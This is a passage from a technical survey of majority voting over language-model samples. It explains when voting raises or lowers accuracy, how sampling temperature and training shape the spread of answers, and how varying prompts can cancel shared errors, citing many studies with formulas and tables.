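| 21 | 99.9% | 2.6% | 61.00% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60.00% |

Going from one vote to three raises overall accuracy by 5.76 points through the easy questions and lowers it by 3.36 through the hard ones. Going from five to seven, the gain on the easy questions is small, and the loss on the hard ones exceeds it by less than a hundredth of a point. Accuracy keeps falling as more votes are added, towards a limit equal to the share of easy questions. In this example, that share happens to equal the accuracy of a single sample. Somebody who compared one sample with several hundred would therefore conclude that voting does nothing, although it would have made the answers to easy questions almost always right and the answers to hard ones almost always wrong.

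Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions, as it did on GPQA Diamond in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*. Using 64 votes instead of one sample lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The gains were fewer but larger, reaching 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, while accuracy fell by no more than 47 points on any question. Accuracy on a question can't fall by more than its starting value, which is low for hard questions.

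### The first measured curves and the best number of votes

Chen and colleagues were the first to describe accuracy that rises and then falls as the number of votes grows. They asked GPT-3.5 each question 400 times, drew sets of different sizes from the stored answers to vote on, and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. They found this pattern on AVERITEC and on a set of 151 high-school physics questions. As the formula predicts, accuracy rose on the questions where the correct answer was the most likely one and fell on the others.

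For a mixture of two kinds of two-answer question they also derived the best number of votes. Let α be the share of easy questions, p₁ the probability of a correct sample on an easy question and p₂ the probability on a hard one. If the curve rises and then falls, it peaks near

K* = 2 ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

At this point, the gain on the easy questions equals the loss on the hard ones. For the mixture in the table, the formula gives 5.96, which rounds up to six votes. Six votes are exactly as accurate as five. The best number of votes rises sharply as the easy questions get harder. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, 60% of the questions were easy, and each sample had a 0.4 probability of being correct on the hard ones. The best number of votes was 5 when that probability was 0.85 on the easy questions, 11 when it was 0.75 and 30 when it was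 0.65.

The conditions under which each shape occurs follow from the signs of the steps. The first step, from one vote to three, is positive if α is above a threshold α*, where

α* / (1 − α*) = (1 − 2p₂) p₂(1 − p₂) / [(2p₁ − 1) p₁(1 − p₁)]

As the number of votes grows, the changes in accuracy shrink more slowly for the kind of question whose probability of a correct answer is closer to one half. That kind eventually determines whether overall accuracy rises or falls. If p₁ + p₂ is above 1, the hard questions are closer to one half.

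| | α above α* | α below α* |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ + p₂ > 1 | rises, then falls | falls throughout |
| p₁ + p₂ < 1 | rises throughout | falls, then rises |

Theorem 2 in Chen and colleagues' paper states these conditions differently, and its inequality for α appears to be reversed. When p₁ + p₂ is above 1, the theorem predicts that accuracy rises steadily if α is above the threshold, and rises then falls if α is below it. The proof assumes that p₁(1 − p₁) is larger than p₂(1 − p₂) in this case, but it is smaller. The 60/40 mixture is a counterexample. Its threshold is 0.467, so the printed theorem predicts a steady rise at α = 0.6, but direct calculation gives a peak at five votes. The error does not affect the formula for K*.

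Real questions come in more than two kinds, so for general use Chen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each question, in which either the error or the accuracy shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of votes. On simulated two-answer data, curves fitted to results from one to five votes predicted accuracy at up to 100 votes with typical errors between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. However, the simulated questions had only two levels of difficulty, which makes extrapolation much easier.

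Picking the best number of votes from a measured curve also gives an overly optimistic score, because the top score is usually due partly to luck on the questions used to pick it. Li and Long measured this with 25 configurations of gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K. They chose the best configuration on one part of the questions, calculated a conventional 95% upper limit for its error rate, and then measured its error rate on the remaining questions. The error rate exceeded the limit in 22.5% of random splits, compared with the expected 5% or so. In the mixture above, three votes and seven differ by less than one point, so a few hundred test questions could not locate the peak.

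### All the curves that are possible

Liu has worked out every shape that a vote-accuracy curve can take when questions have two possible answers and the calls are independent. If one question has q = 0.7 and another has q = 0.3, their average accuracy is 50% with any number of votes, because voting raises accuracy on the first as much as it lowers it on the second. Removing such pairs leaves a surplus of either easy or hard questions at each distance from one half. Liu weights each surplus by |2q − 1|, counts the hard ones as negative and calls the resulting list the voting signature.

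The signature and the whole curve determine each other. If every surplus is on the easy side, the curve never falls, even if the set includes many questions that the model usually gets wrong. If every surplus is on the hard side, the curve never rises. With surpluses on both sides, the curve can change direction, because later steps depend more and more on questions the model gets right about half the time. It can do so several times, and Liu constructs a set of questions for which it does so infinitely often. A curve's rises and falls never total more than 50 percentage points.

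Liu illustrates the variety with five sets of questions on which a single sample is right 75% of the time. The table adds the accuracy of a majority vote over five samples, calculated from the binomial formula.

| Questions in the set | 1 vote | 5 votes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 always right, 1/4 always wrong | 75% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2/3 always right, 1/3 at q = 0.25 | 75% | 70.1% | 66.7% |
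| 7/12 always right, 5/24 at 0.6, 5/24 at 0.2 | 75% | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| 7/10 at q = 0.9, 3/10 at 0.4 | 75% | 78.9% | 70.0% |
| 24/49 always right, 25/49 at 0.51 | 75% | 75.4% | 100% |

Accuracy on the third set is lowest at five votes and rises above its starting point as more votes are added. On the fourth set, it peaks at five votes and later falls below its starting point. A developer who tested both sets with five votes would therefore adopt voting for the fourth, where many votes lower accuracy, and reject it for the third, where many votes raise it.

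As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions with q above one half, plus half the share at exactly one half. Accuracy at a few vote counts doesn't reveal this limit. Five votes would give 51.9% accuracy if every question had q = 0.51 and 48.1% if every question had q = 0.49, but the limits would be 100% and 0%. Liu proves that no fixed, finite set of vote counts is enough to determine the limit for every possible set of questions. Forecasts of accuracy with hundreds of votes therefore depend on assumptions about how many questions have q close to one half.

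The classification also applies to multiple-choice questions with K options if all the wrong options are equally likely, but the turning point is then 1/K instead of one half. It does not hold for multiple-choice questions in general, because accuracy also depends on how the errors divide among the wrong options.

### What two labelled calls reveal

Measuring a full vote-accuracy curve takes many samples per question. In the companion paper *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) examines how much can be learned from only two samples per question, given a set of two-answer questions with known answers. Each question then falls into one of three groups: both samples right, one right, or both wrong.

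Let μ be the accuracy of a single call and ν the share of questions on which both calls are right. These estimate the averages of q and q² over the questions. The accuracy of three votes is the average of 3q² − 2q³, so the average of q³ is the only missing piece, and the first two averages limit it. Three-vote accuracy must lie between

ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ) and 3ν − 2ν²/μ

Suppose both calls are right on 60% of questions, exactly one is right on 30% and neither is right on 10%. Then μ is 75% and ν is 60%, and three votes have an accuracy between 78% and 84%. Voting is therefore certain to help here, apart from sampling error in the three shares. In general, three votes are more accurate than one for every set of questions that fits the data if the two calls disagree more than twice as often as they are both wrong.

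Voting may still help when the condition fails. In the 60/40 mixture, two calls are both right on 42% of questions, disagree on 36% and are both wrong on 22%. The disagreement rate is less than twice the both-wrong rate, so a gain is not certain. Given these shares, the accuracy of a three-call vote could be anywhere from 58.2% to 67.2%, and its true value is 62.4%. The range is much wider for large votes, where Liu's formulas put the accuracy approached as votes are added anywhere between 24% and 96%.

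The share of questions on which two calls disagree also limits how much voting can change accuracy. Going from one vote to three can change it by at most half that share. If two calls disagree on 2% of questions, accuracy can rise or fall by at most one percentage point.

Liu tested the method with Llama 3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates. Liu fixed two settings in advance and tested each on 6,144 new examples. In both, two calls per example were enough to establish that voting over three calls would raise accuracy. Liu then made a third call on 1,024 of the examples to measure the gain directly.

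| Setting | Gain established from two calls | Gain measured with a third call |
|---|---|---|
| QQP, Llama 3.1-8B | at least 0.70 points | 3.22 points (1.70 to 4.75) |
| QNLI, Phi-4-mini | at least 0.72 points | 4.65 points (3.38 to 5.93) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The guaranteed gains are much smaller than the measured ones because they must hold for the least favourable set of questions that fits the data. Both settings used a temperature of 2, at which the calls often disagreed.

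By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B's two calls at a temperature of 0.2 disagreed on only about 0.6% of the QNLI examples. After allowing for sampling error, Liu could rule out a gain of more than 0.46 points from three votes and 0.47 from five, without running either. Qwen had the highest single-call accuracy of the three models on both tasks, and five votes raised it by at most 0.17 points on QNLI and 0.04 on QQP.

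A model that is worse with one call can therefore be better after a vote. On QNLI, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2 trailed Llama at 0.2 by 0.86 points with a single call and led by 1.04 points after five votes. Limits calculated from two calls don't always show whether voting helps. On the GSM8K word problems, they included both gains and losses, while nine calls per question showed gains in how often more than half of the calls were correct.

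### When samples share their mistakes

Voting can do little for a model that rarely finds the correct answer. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, compared voting on stronger and weaker open models. Compared with greedy decoding, 50 votes raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 63.3% to 77.7% on MATH-500, and from 66.6% to 92.1% on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. When the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct classified chemical reactions, its samples were varied enough, but too few of them were correct. Its vote never exceeded 6.9% accuracy at any temperature they tried, while always naming the most common class would have scored 31.9%.

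Voting can also fail with a strong model when the task consists of many small decisions. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list the faulty cells in 100 tables of public US data with artificially inserted errors, such as typos and missing values. They scored the lists with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of listed cells that are faulty, with recall, the share of faulty cells that are listed.

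| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run at temperature 0 | 0.191 | 0.279 | 0.172 |
| Vote over 3 samples at temperature 0.7 | 0.178 | 0.291 | 0.149 |
| Vote over 5 samples at temperature 0.7 | 0.176 | 0.268 | 0.158 |

The fairest comparison for the five-sample vote is the average score of its own five samples, which was 0.187. The vote did worse than that average on 62 of the 100 tables. The overall difference is small, but if voting were equally likely to help or hurt on each table, the chance of it doing worse on 62 or more would be only about 1%. With three samples, the vote and the average both scored 0.178.

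The jury theorem explains the result if we treat each cell as a separate yes-or-no question. A single run found only about 17% of the faulty cells, so for most of them the model's most likely answer was "no fault". Suppose a sample detects a particular fault 30% of the time. A majority of five samples detects it only 16% of the time, because one or two detections are outvoted. Voting removes occasional false alarms in the same way, which should raise precision, but in this experiment precision rose slightly with three samples and fell with five.

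Parmar and colleagues also checked whether the samples were too similar. On average, two samples shared 68% of the cells that at least one of them listed, so the lists differed considerably. Voting helped no more on tables where the samples differed most than on tables where they were nearly the same. The samples varied in which cells they listed, but they tended to miss the same faults, including those the model had already missed at temperature 0.

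## How sampling temperature changes the result of a vote

Voting only helps if the samples differ, and raising the temperature is the simplest way to make them differ. If the whole answer is one token, temperature changes only how many votes are needed to find the most likely answer, but if the answer comes after a chain of thought, temperature can also change which answer is most likely.

### One-token answers and reasoned answers

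In the example of Australia's capital, Canberra is the most probable token at every temperature, so a large enough vote always returns it. A higher temperature only shrinks its margin. The table shows how many votes are enough for a 95% chance of returning Canberra, according to Hoeffding's inequality.

| Temperature | Margin | Sufficient number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 42 |
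| 2 | 0.20 | 186 |

Greedy decoding returns Canberra in one call. With one-token answers, a vote therefore converges to the answer that a single greedy call would give. If that answer is wrong, changing the temperature will not correct it. The vote can differ from the greedy answer when several tokens mean the same thing, such as "Yes" and "yes", because the program that counts the votes adds them together.

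When the model reasons before answering, however, temperature can change which answer is most likely. Suppose the model has four reasoning paths, and at T = 1 one path with probability 0.4 leads to answer A, while three with probability 0.2 each lead to B. The model chooses its path with the first token, so at any other temperature a path's probability is proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 0.5, squaring the probabilities gives relative weights of 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B. At T = 2, taking square roots gives 0.63 for A and 3 × 0.45 = 1.34 for B.

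| Temperature | Answer A | Answer B | Large vote returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% | A |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | B |
| 2 | 32% | 68% | B |

The two answers are equally probable when 2^(1/T) = 3, or T ≈ 0.63. Below that temperature, extra samples make A more likely to win the vote, and above it they make B more likely to win. Raising the temperature therefore shifts the vote away from an answer with one very probable route and towards an answer with many routes. If correct answers tend to have more routes, as Wang and colleagues expected, a higher temperature should help the vote. The effect is harder to predict in real chains of thought because they branch at many tokens and the software applies the temperature at each one.

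### The trade-off between accurate and varied samples

High temperatures also make the model more likely to pick a token that makes no sense. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, illustrate this with a simple simulation. At each step there are 10 proper next tokens with logits around 0 and 30,000 improper ones with a logit of −10. If we ignore the small differences among the proper tokens, the probability that the first token is improper is 0.0006% at T = 0.5, 0.2% at T = 0.7, 12% at T = 1 and 79% at T = 1.5. Each improper token is very unlikely, but there are so many of them that their combined probability rises sharply over a narrow range of temperatures. Mistakes also make later mistakes more likely. In the simulation, an improper token raises the error probability p to 1 − (1 − p)², while a proper one lowers it to p²,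 though never below its starting value.

The best temperature for a vote is a compromise that depends on the number of samples. Suppose 70% of the questions in a set are easy and 30% are hard. At a low temperature, 98% of samples are correct on the easy questions. On the hard ones, 43% are correct and 57% give the same wrong answer. At a high temperature, many samples make errors and end in answers that never repeat, so 72% are correct on the easy questions. On the hard ones, 45% are correct and 30% give the most common wrong answer.

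| Votes | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.5% | 63.9% |
| 3 | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 87.6% |
| No limit | 70% | 100% |

The high temperature scores almost 18 points lower with a single call, but higher with five or more votes. The stray answers have little effect on a large vote because they differ from each other.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, found this pattern in real models on mathematics problems, varying the temperature in steps of 0.1. As the temperature rose, the accuracy of single samples tended to fall, while the accuracy at which the vote settled tended to rise, often peaking near T = 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower. They suspect the peak is near 1 because developers usually train models at that temperature.

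The position of the peak is less certain than the pattern. Li and colleagues treated a vote as settled once adding five more samples changed accuracy by less than one question. At high temperatures many questions have small margins, so accuracy can change slowly enough to meet this condition long before it reaches its limit.

The choice of temperature matters much more for some models than for others. Li and colleagues tested voting on GSM8K with 40 votes. Llama-3-8B averaged 62.5% accuracy over ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and reached 67.4% at the best one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was trained specially for mathematics, averaged 95.4% and reached 96.2% at its best temperature.

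Specialised training also seems to raise the temperature that works best for a model. Du and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B on the MATH benchmark. The best temperatures were lowest for the version with only general pretraining, higher for the one trained to follow instructions, and highest for the one trained on mathematics problems. They recommend 0.5 to 0.7 for general models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models trained on the task. For each version, the best range changed little as the number of samples rose above 32.

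### Choosing a temperature without knowing the answers

The obvious way to choose a temperature is to try several on questions with known answers, but often there are none. Du and colleagues' method, TURN, uses the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities instead:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when the model gives one token all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. As the temperature rises, the average entropy of the generated text increases slowly at first and then jumps. When the researchers recalculated the entropy of the same greedily decoded text at higher temperatures, it stayed low. The jump must therefore come from changes in the text itself, not just from temperature flattening the probabilities. This suggests that the model has started to write nonsense and can no longer predict the next token with much certainty.

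TURN looks for the temperature just before this happens:

1. Pick questions at random and generate an answer to each at temperatures 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. Average the entropy over all tokens at each temperature and take the logarithm.
3. Find the lowest temperature at which the curve of these logarithms starts to bend upwards, meaning that entropy is growing faster than exponentially.
4. Use this temperature for a majority vote, or add 0.1 for best-of-n, which tolerates more bad samples because only one has to be right.

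The method needs the model's token probabilities, which some hosted services don't provide. About 40 answers per temperature are enough. With that many, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy was 0.2 points lower at the chosen temperature than at the best one, and with 10 answers it was 0.9 points lower.

Du and colleagues tested TURN with 13 open models on 200 MATH problems, using votes over 128 samples, and with 13 models on 100 short programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark. They counted a programming task as solved if any sample passed the tests, which amounts to best-of-n with a perfect scorer. The table shows the average loss compared with each model's best temperature.

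| Temperature | MATH, majority vote | MBPP, perfect best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for all models | 8.6 points | 22.5 points |
| 0.5 for all models | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 for all models | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 for all models | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 for all models | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Chosen by TURN | 0.3 | 0.5 |

On MATH, TURN beat a fixed temperature of 0.7 by half a percentage point, or one problem in 200. It is mainly useful for avoiding a bad temperature, since the best fixed temperature was 0.7 for voting and 0.9 for programming, and finding those values required the correct answers. In the MATH experiments, the models could draw only from the 20 most probable tokens at each step. This removes most improper tokens, so the high temperatures that worked well there, up to 1.5 for some models, may be too high without the restriction.

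Li and colleagues' method adjusts the temperature separately for each question during the vote. After five samples, it measures the gap between the vote shares of the two leading answers. If the gap is clearly larger than 1.16/√N, where N is the total number of samples, the temperature rises by 0.1 to explore other answers. If the gap is clearly smaller, the temperature falls by 0.1 so a winner emerges sooner. The method repeats this check halfway through, then takes a majority vote over all N samples.

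The threshold comes from a statistical test at the 5% level, but the derivation treats the two vote shares as independent. Because a vote for one answer can't go to the other, the gap between them varies more than the derivation assumes. If two answers are equally likely and no others receive votes, the actual error rate is about 12%. The method still works reasonably well in practice, perhaps because it changes the temperature by at most 0.2 in total. For Llama-3-8B with 40 samples on GSM8K, it raised the average accuracy over ten starting temperatures from 62.5% to 64.3%, but the best accuracy only from 67.4% to 67.6%. Across 15 models, it likewise mostly reduced the accuracy lost to a poor starting temperature.

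### How the best temperature differs between questions

The temperature that works best on average may not be the best one for many individual questions. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how often four open models answered each question correctly at 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each temperature. They measured single-call accuracy and pass@k, but not majority votes.

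They found that on questions greedy decoding gets right, accuracy only falls as the temperature rises, while on questions it gets wrong, accuracy rises to a single peak and then falls. For some of the questions with a peak, a very low temperature is enough to move the model off its wrong greedy answer. The fitted curves can have at most one peak by construction, so the evidence for a single peak is how closely the curves match the raw success rates. The researchers report that few questions deviated and that most of the deviations could have been noise.

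The best temperature depends on the model and the task at least as much as on the question's difficulty. On MATH-500, excluding questions with a peak near zero, the average best temperature rose from 0.49 for the easiest questions to 0.70 for the hardest with Mistral 7B Instruct, and from 0.74 to 0.90 with GPT-OSS 20B. With Qwen3-8B, it fell slightly, from 1.14 to 0.99.

The best temperatures were much higher on Hi-ToM, a multiple-choice test about what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs, where Qwen3-8B's average rose from 1.89 to 3.19. Guessing may explain part of this. The analysis included only questions that the model got right less than 30% of the time even at its best temperature, and each question had 15 options. If a model nearly always picks the same wrong option, making its choices more random raises its accuracy towards 1 in 15, which improves pass@k but doesn't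 help a vote.

Orly and colleagues tested whether one temperature can work for many questions by looking at the range of temperatures in which accuracy on each question is at least half of its peak. Harder questions had narrower ranges, and the ranges overlapped less. On MATH-500, a single temperature was within the range of every question in the easiest group. In the hardest group, the best single temperature was within the range of only one third to two thirds of the questions, depending on the model.

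The next table shows results for two models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. It leaves out problems that a model almost never solved.

| Temperature | GPT-OSS 20B, one sample | GPT-OSS 20B, pass@256 | Mistral 7B, one sample | Mistral 7B, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34.4% | 78.4% | 17.8% | 34.9% |
| 0.5 | 38.9% | 92.6% | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.9 | 40.8% | 94.5% | 15.4% | 82.2% |
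| 1.4 | 27.0% | 84.1% | 7.2% | 67.1% |
| 2.0 | 0.7% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

As the temperature rises from 0.5 to 0.9, Mistral's single samples get worse but a large set of samples solves more problems, which is the usual trade-off. A higher temperature usually lowers single-call accuracy, but GPT-OSS 20B's rises by more than six points from 0.1 to 0.9. Both models' accuracy collapses at a temperature of 2.

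### Mixing temperatures

If different questions need different temperatures, one could draw samples at several temperatures. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested this in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, using four small Qwen3 models and five benchmarks. They compared 1,024 samples at T = 0.6 with a mixture of 1,024 samples at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. The share of questions solved by at least one sample was 7.3 points higher on average with the mixture.

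However, the mixture had twelve times as many samples. In a fairer comparison, using Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, the researchers drew 13,312 samples at a single temperature, which solved no more problems than 1,024 had. The mixture solved two more of the 30 problems (6.67 percentage points). On another problem, two of 1,024 samples were right at T = 0.7 and none at T = 0.9. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that some problems are solvable only at certain temperatures. But if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a set of 1,024 samples would still have a 14% chance of containing no correct answer. An answer this rare could not win a vote, and average accuracy was almost the same at all temperatures.

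Orly and colleagues found that mixing temperatures had little advantage over a single temperature chosen to suit the number of samples. For Mistral on LiveCodeBench, the best temperature was 0.3 for one sample, 0.8 for 16 and 1.0 for 1,024. They calculated the best possible mixture for each of four sample sizes, with four models and three benchmarks. The mixture did not score higher than the best single temperature in any of these 48 cases. The comparison slightly favours the single temperature, because they chose and scored it on the same questions but scored the mixture on questions it had not been fitted to. Spreading samples equally over all temperatures did worse. With 16 samples, Mistral solved 41.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems this way, compared with 47.5% at T = 0.8, but that was much better than the 26.6% it solved at T = 0.1.

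Mixing temperatures gains so little for a simple reason. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures. A sample is correct with a small probability p at a question's own best temperature, and with probability c at a temperature in between. If we split k samples evenly between the two best temperatures, each question gets k/2 useful samples and remains unsolved with a probability of about exp(−kp/2). If we draw all k samples at the temperature in between, that probability is about exp(−kc). Splitting is better only if p is more than twice c, and most questions of similar difficulty have best temperatures too close together for that.

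These results are about finding at least one correct sample, and a vote can behave differently. If half of the samples come from each of two temperatures, a large vote returns the answer with the highest average probability. In the four-path example, mixing T = 0.5 and T = 2 gives B 55% of the votes. B wins, but with a much smaller margin than at T = 2 alone. Mixing can also correct an answer that both temperatures get wrong, provided that they favour different mistakes:

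| Samples | Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| High temperature | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Half from each | 40% | 30% | 30% |

How often this happens in real models is unclear. Li and colleagues' adaptive method also pools votes from up to three temperatures, but the temperatures are close together, and the method hardly improved on the best fixed temperature. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) found in *Monte Carlo Temperature* that samples taken at varying temperatures estimated a model's uncertainty as well as samples taken at the best fixed one. They did not test whether the most frequent answer was correct more often.

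### When temperature leaves the winner unchanged

Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, report that temperature affects the accuracy and variety of individual responses but "rarely has an effect on the final answer of the ensemble". They give no figures, so this is weak evidence on its own. They suggest that a higher temperature moves probability from the correct answer and the most common wrong answer to all the others, without changing the balance between those two. A large vote would then have the same winner, but finding it would take more samples.

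The softmax changes that balance as the temperature changes. Among votes for Canberra or Sydney, Sydney's share is 12% at T = 0.5, 27% at T = 1 and 38% at T = 2. That share stays below one half, so Canberra still wins. In the four-path example, A's share crosses one half, so the winner changes.

Most of Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues' tasks were of the first kind. In one set of experiments, Llama 3 solved arithmetic problems without showing its work. In another, a smaller version of the model read heart examination reports and extracted three items, such as the severity of a leaking valve. These answers are only a few tokens long, and the model writes little reasoning before them, so there is little opportunity for several routes to one answer to add up. They also had Llama 3 solve arithmetic problems step by step, but these leave less room for different methods than competition problems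 do.

The finding is therefore compatible with the others if the vote is large, the temperature stays moderate, and either the answers are short or one answer is well ahead. Similarly, when Parmar and colleagues searched for faulty table cells, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 missed the same faults as a single run at 0. Even for reasoned answers, some of the models that Du and colleagues tested stayed within two percentage points of their best accuracy at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.3. Temperature matters more when several routes to an answer compete, when there are only a few votes, or when it is high enough to produce nonsense. Even if the winner changes on only 5% of questions, accuracy can move by up to five points.

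### How training narrows the spread

Two models sampled at the same temperature can produce very different amounts of variety, depending on their training. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, trained the small model Gemma-2-2B on worked solutions to mathematics problems and drew 100 samples per test question at several stages of training. As training went on, single-call accuracy rose, but the samples became more alike in their final answers, wording and arithmetic operations. The model increasingly gave one solution to each question, so it was almost always right on some questions and almost never right on others. Pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell.

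Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, can narrow the spread of answers further. Dang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with several equally good actions and one bad one. Each time the model chooses a good action, training makes that action more probable, so it is chosen and rewarded more often. Small random differences grow until one good action has nearly all the probability. A common safeguard penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. With one standard algorithm, this penalty keeps the good actions in their original proportions but doesn't make them more varied.

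This loss of variety isn't always bad for a vote. If training teaches the four-path model to use only one of the three paths to B, the model gives the right answer every time and voting adds nothing. The loss does harm when the model consistently gives a wrong answer, since more samples will repeat it. Current training evidently leaves some useful variety, as voting still raised the accuracy of reasoning models by 3 to 15 points in tests by Fu and colleagues.

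Raising the temperature can restore some of the spread. When Dang and colleagues sampled their final model at T = 1.5, its answers became more varied, but average accuracy fell. Averaging the parameters of an early and a late version of the model worked better, improving both single-call accuracy and pass@k. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the selected answer was 5 to 7 points higher with many samples.

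A model trained by reinforcement learning may also need a higher temperature than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues ran Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of Qwen3-4B trained this way, at T = 1.4, as its developers suggested. It solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once in 128 samples. When Wu and colleagues combined the original Qwen3-4B's samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.4, it also solved 27 problems, though not the same 27.

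### Models with a fixed temperature

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as GPT-OSS or Qwen3, can choose the temperature. With a hosted reasoning model, whether users can set it depends on the provider, the version and, as in *AgentFairBench*, the software between the user and the model, so users need to check the current documentation for the exact model they call.

Even when users can set the temperature, it may not fully control how much the samples vary. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models worked as agents on 20 questions, five times each, at different temperatures. All four took more varied sequences of actions as the temperature rose. At T = 0, the Claude and Gemini models repeated the same sequence almost every time, but Llama still took 2.3 different sequences per question on average, and GPT-5 varied as well. Each step an agent takes depends on the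 result of the previous one, so a small difference, for example from rounding on a shared server, can change all the later steps.

A fixed temperature near 1 is not a serious problem for a large vote, because Li and colleagues often found the best results there. It is more of a problem with three or five samples, which tend to work better at a lower temperature. With the temperature fixed, users who want more variety have to get it from the prompt.

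## Varying the prompt to spread the answers

Drawing more samples from one prompt gives a better estimate of that prompt's answer distribution, but it doesn't remove errors that all the samples share. Varying the wording changes the distribution, so these shared errors can cancel. For example, if one wording raises the answers by ten and another lowers them by ten, the errors cancel in the average.

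### Averaging over prompts as well as samples

Suppose a user writes P versions of a question, draws K samples from each and averages all the answers. Each answer contains an error common to all versions, an error specific to its version and a random error specific to that sample. If the versions are independent draws from one pool of wordings, the variance of the average is

(prompt variance)/P + (sampling variance)/(PK)

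The table shows four ways to spend 20 calls when the prompt variance is 4 and the sampling variance is 1.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | From prompts | From sampling | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4.05 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The sampling part of the variance depends only on the total number of calls, so for a fixed number of calls, using each prompt once gives the lowest variance. The formula leaves out any error that all the prompts share. If every prompt produces answers that are 2 too high, the expected squared error falls from 8.05 to 4.25, and adding more prompts cannot bring it below 4.

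*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a longer version of the formula for benchmark scores. It separates a wording's effect on all questions from its extra effect on a particular question. These question-specific effects largely average out over a long benchmark, but both kinds of effect matter to someone who needs the answer to a single question.

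As with mixed temperatures, a large vote that takes the same number of samples from each prompt returns the answer with the highest average probability across the prompts. Suppose three wordings of a yes-or-no question give the correct answer with probabilities of 70%, 65% and 30%. A large vote over all three is right because the average is 55%, even though a large vote on the third wording alone is wrong.

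Voting over samples from one prompt does not remove that prompt's effect on the answers. Wang and colleagues wrote three sets of worked examples for PaLM. With greedy decoding, the model scored 56.5%, 54.6% and 54.0% on the three sets. With voting, it scored 74.4%, 72.1% and 70.4%, so the gap between the best and worst set grew from 2.5 to 4.0 points.

### Five kinds of variation

| What changes | Example | Error it should cancel |
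|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Rate this article", "Grade this article" | Reactions to particular words |
| Order of options | Canberra listed first, then last | Preference for a position in the list |
| Worked examples | A five-star review, then a two-star one | Pull towards the example's answer or method |
| Persona or approach | "You are an economist", "You are an engineer" | Reliance on one way of tackling the problem |
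| Hints | "I think it's about 50", "I think it's about 500" | Pull towards a suggested answer |

Reordering the answer options is the easiest variation to balance. With four options, four rotations put every option in every position once, so a constant preference for one position helps all options equally. The vote-counting program has to track the content of each option, because the letter A may stand for a different answer in each version.

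Prompts can vary in persona and approach as well as in wording. The method in *Diversity of Thought Improves Reasoning Abilities of LLMs* (2023) pairs personas with ways of solving a problem and sends each pair in a separate call. A variant uses fewer calls by putting all the pairs into one prompt, but earlier solutions can then influence later ones. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026), Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues combined reasoning in words with reasoning by writing a program. This reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 9.3, and two samples were enough for 78.6% of tasks.

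Misleading hints are the riskiest way to vary a prompt, whether the question asks for one number or an interval. Opposite hints cancel only if they shift the answers by the same amount, and a user who can remove a hint doesn't need to balance it with another.

### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

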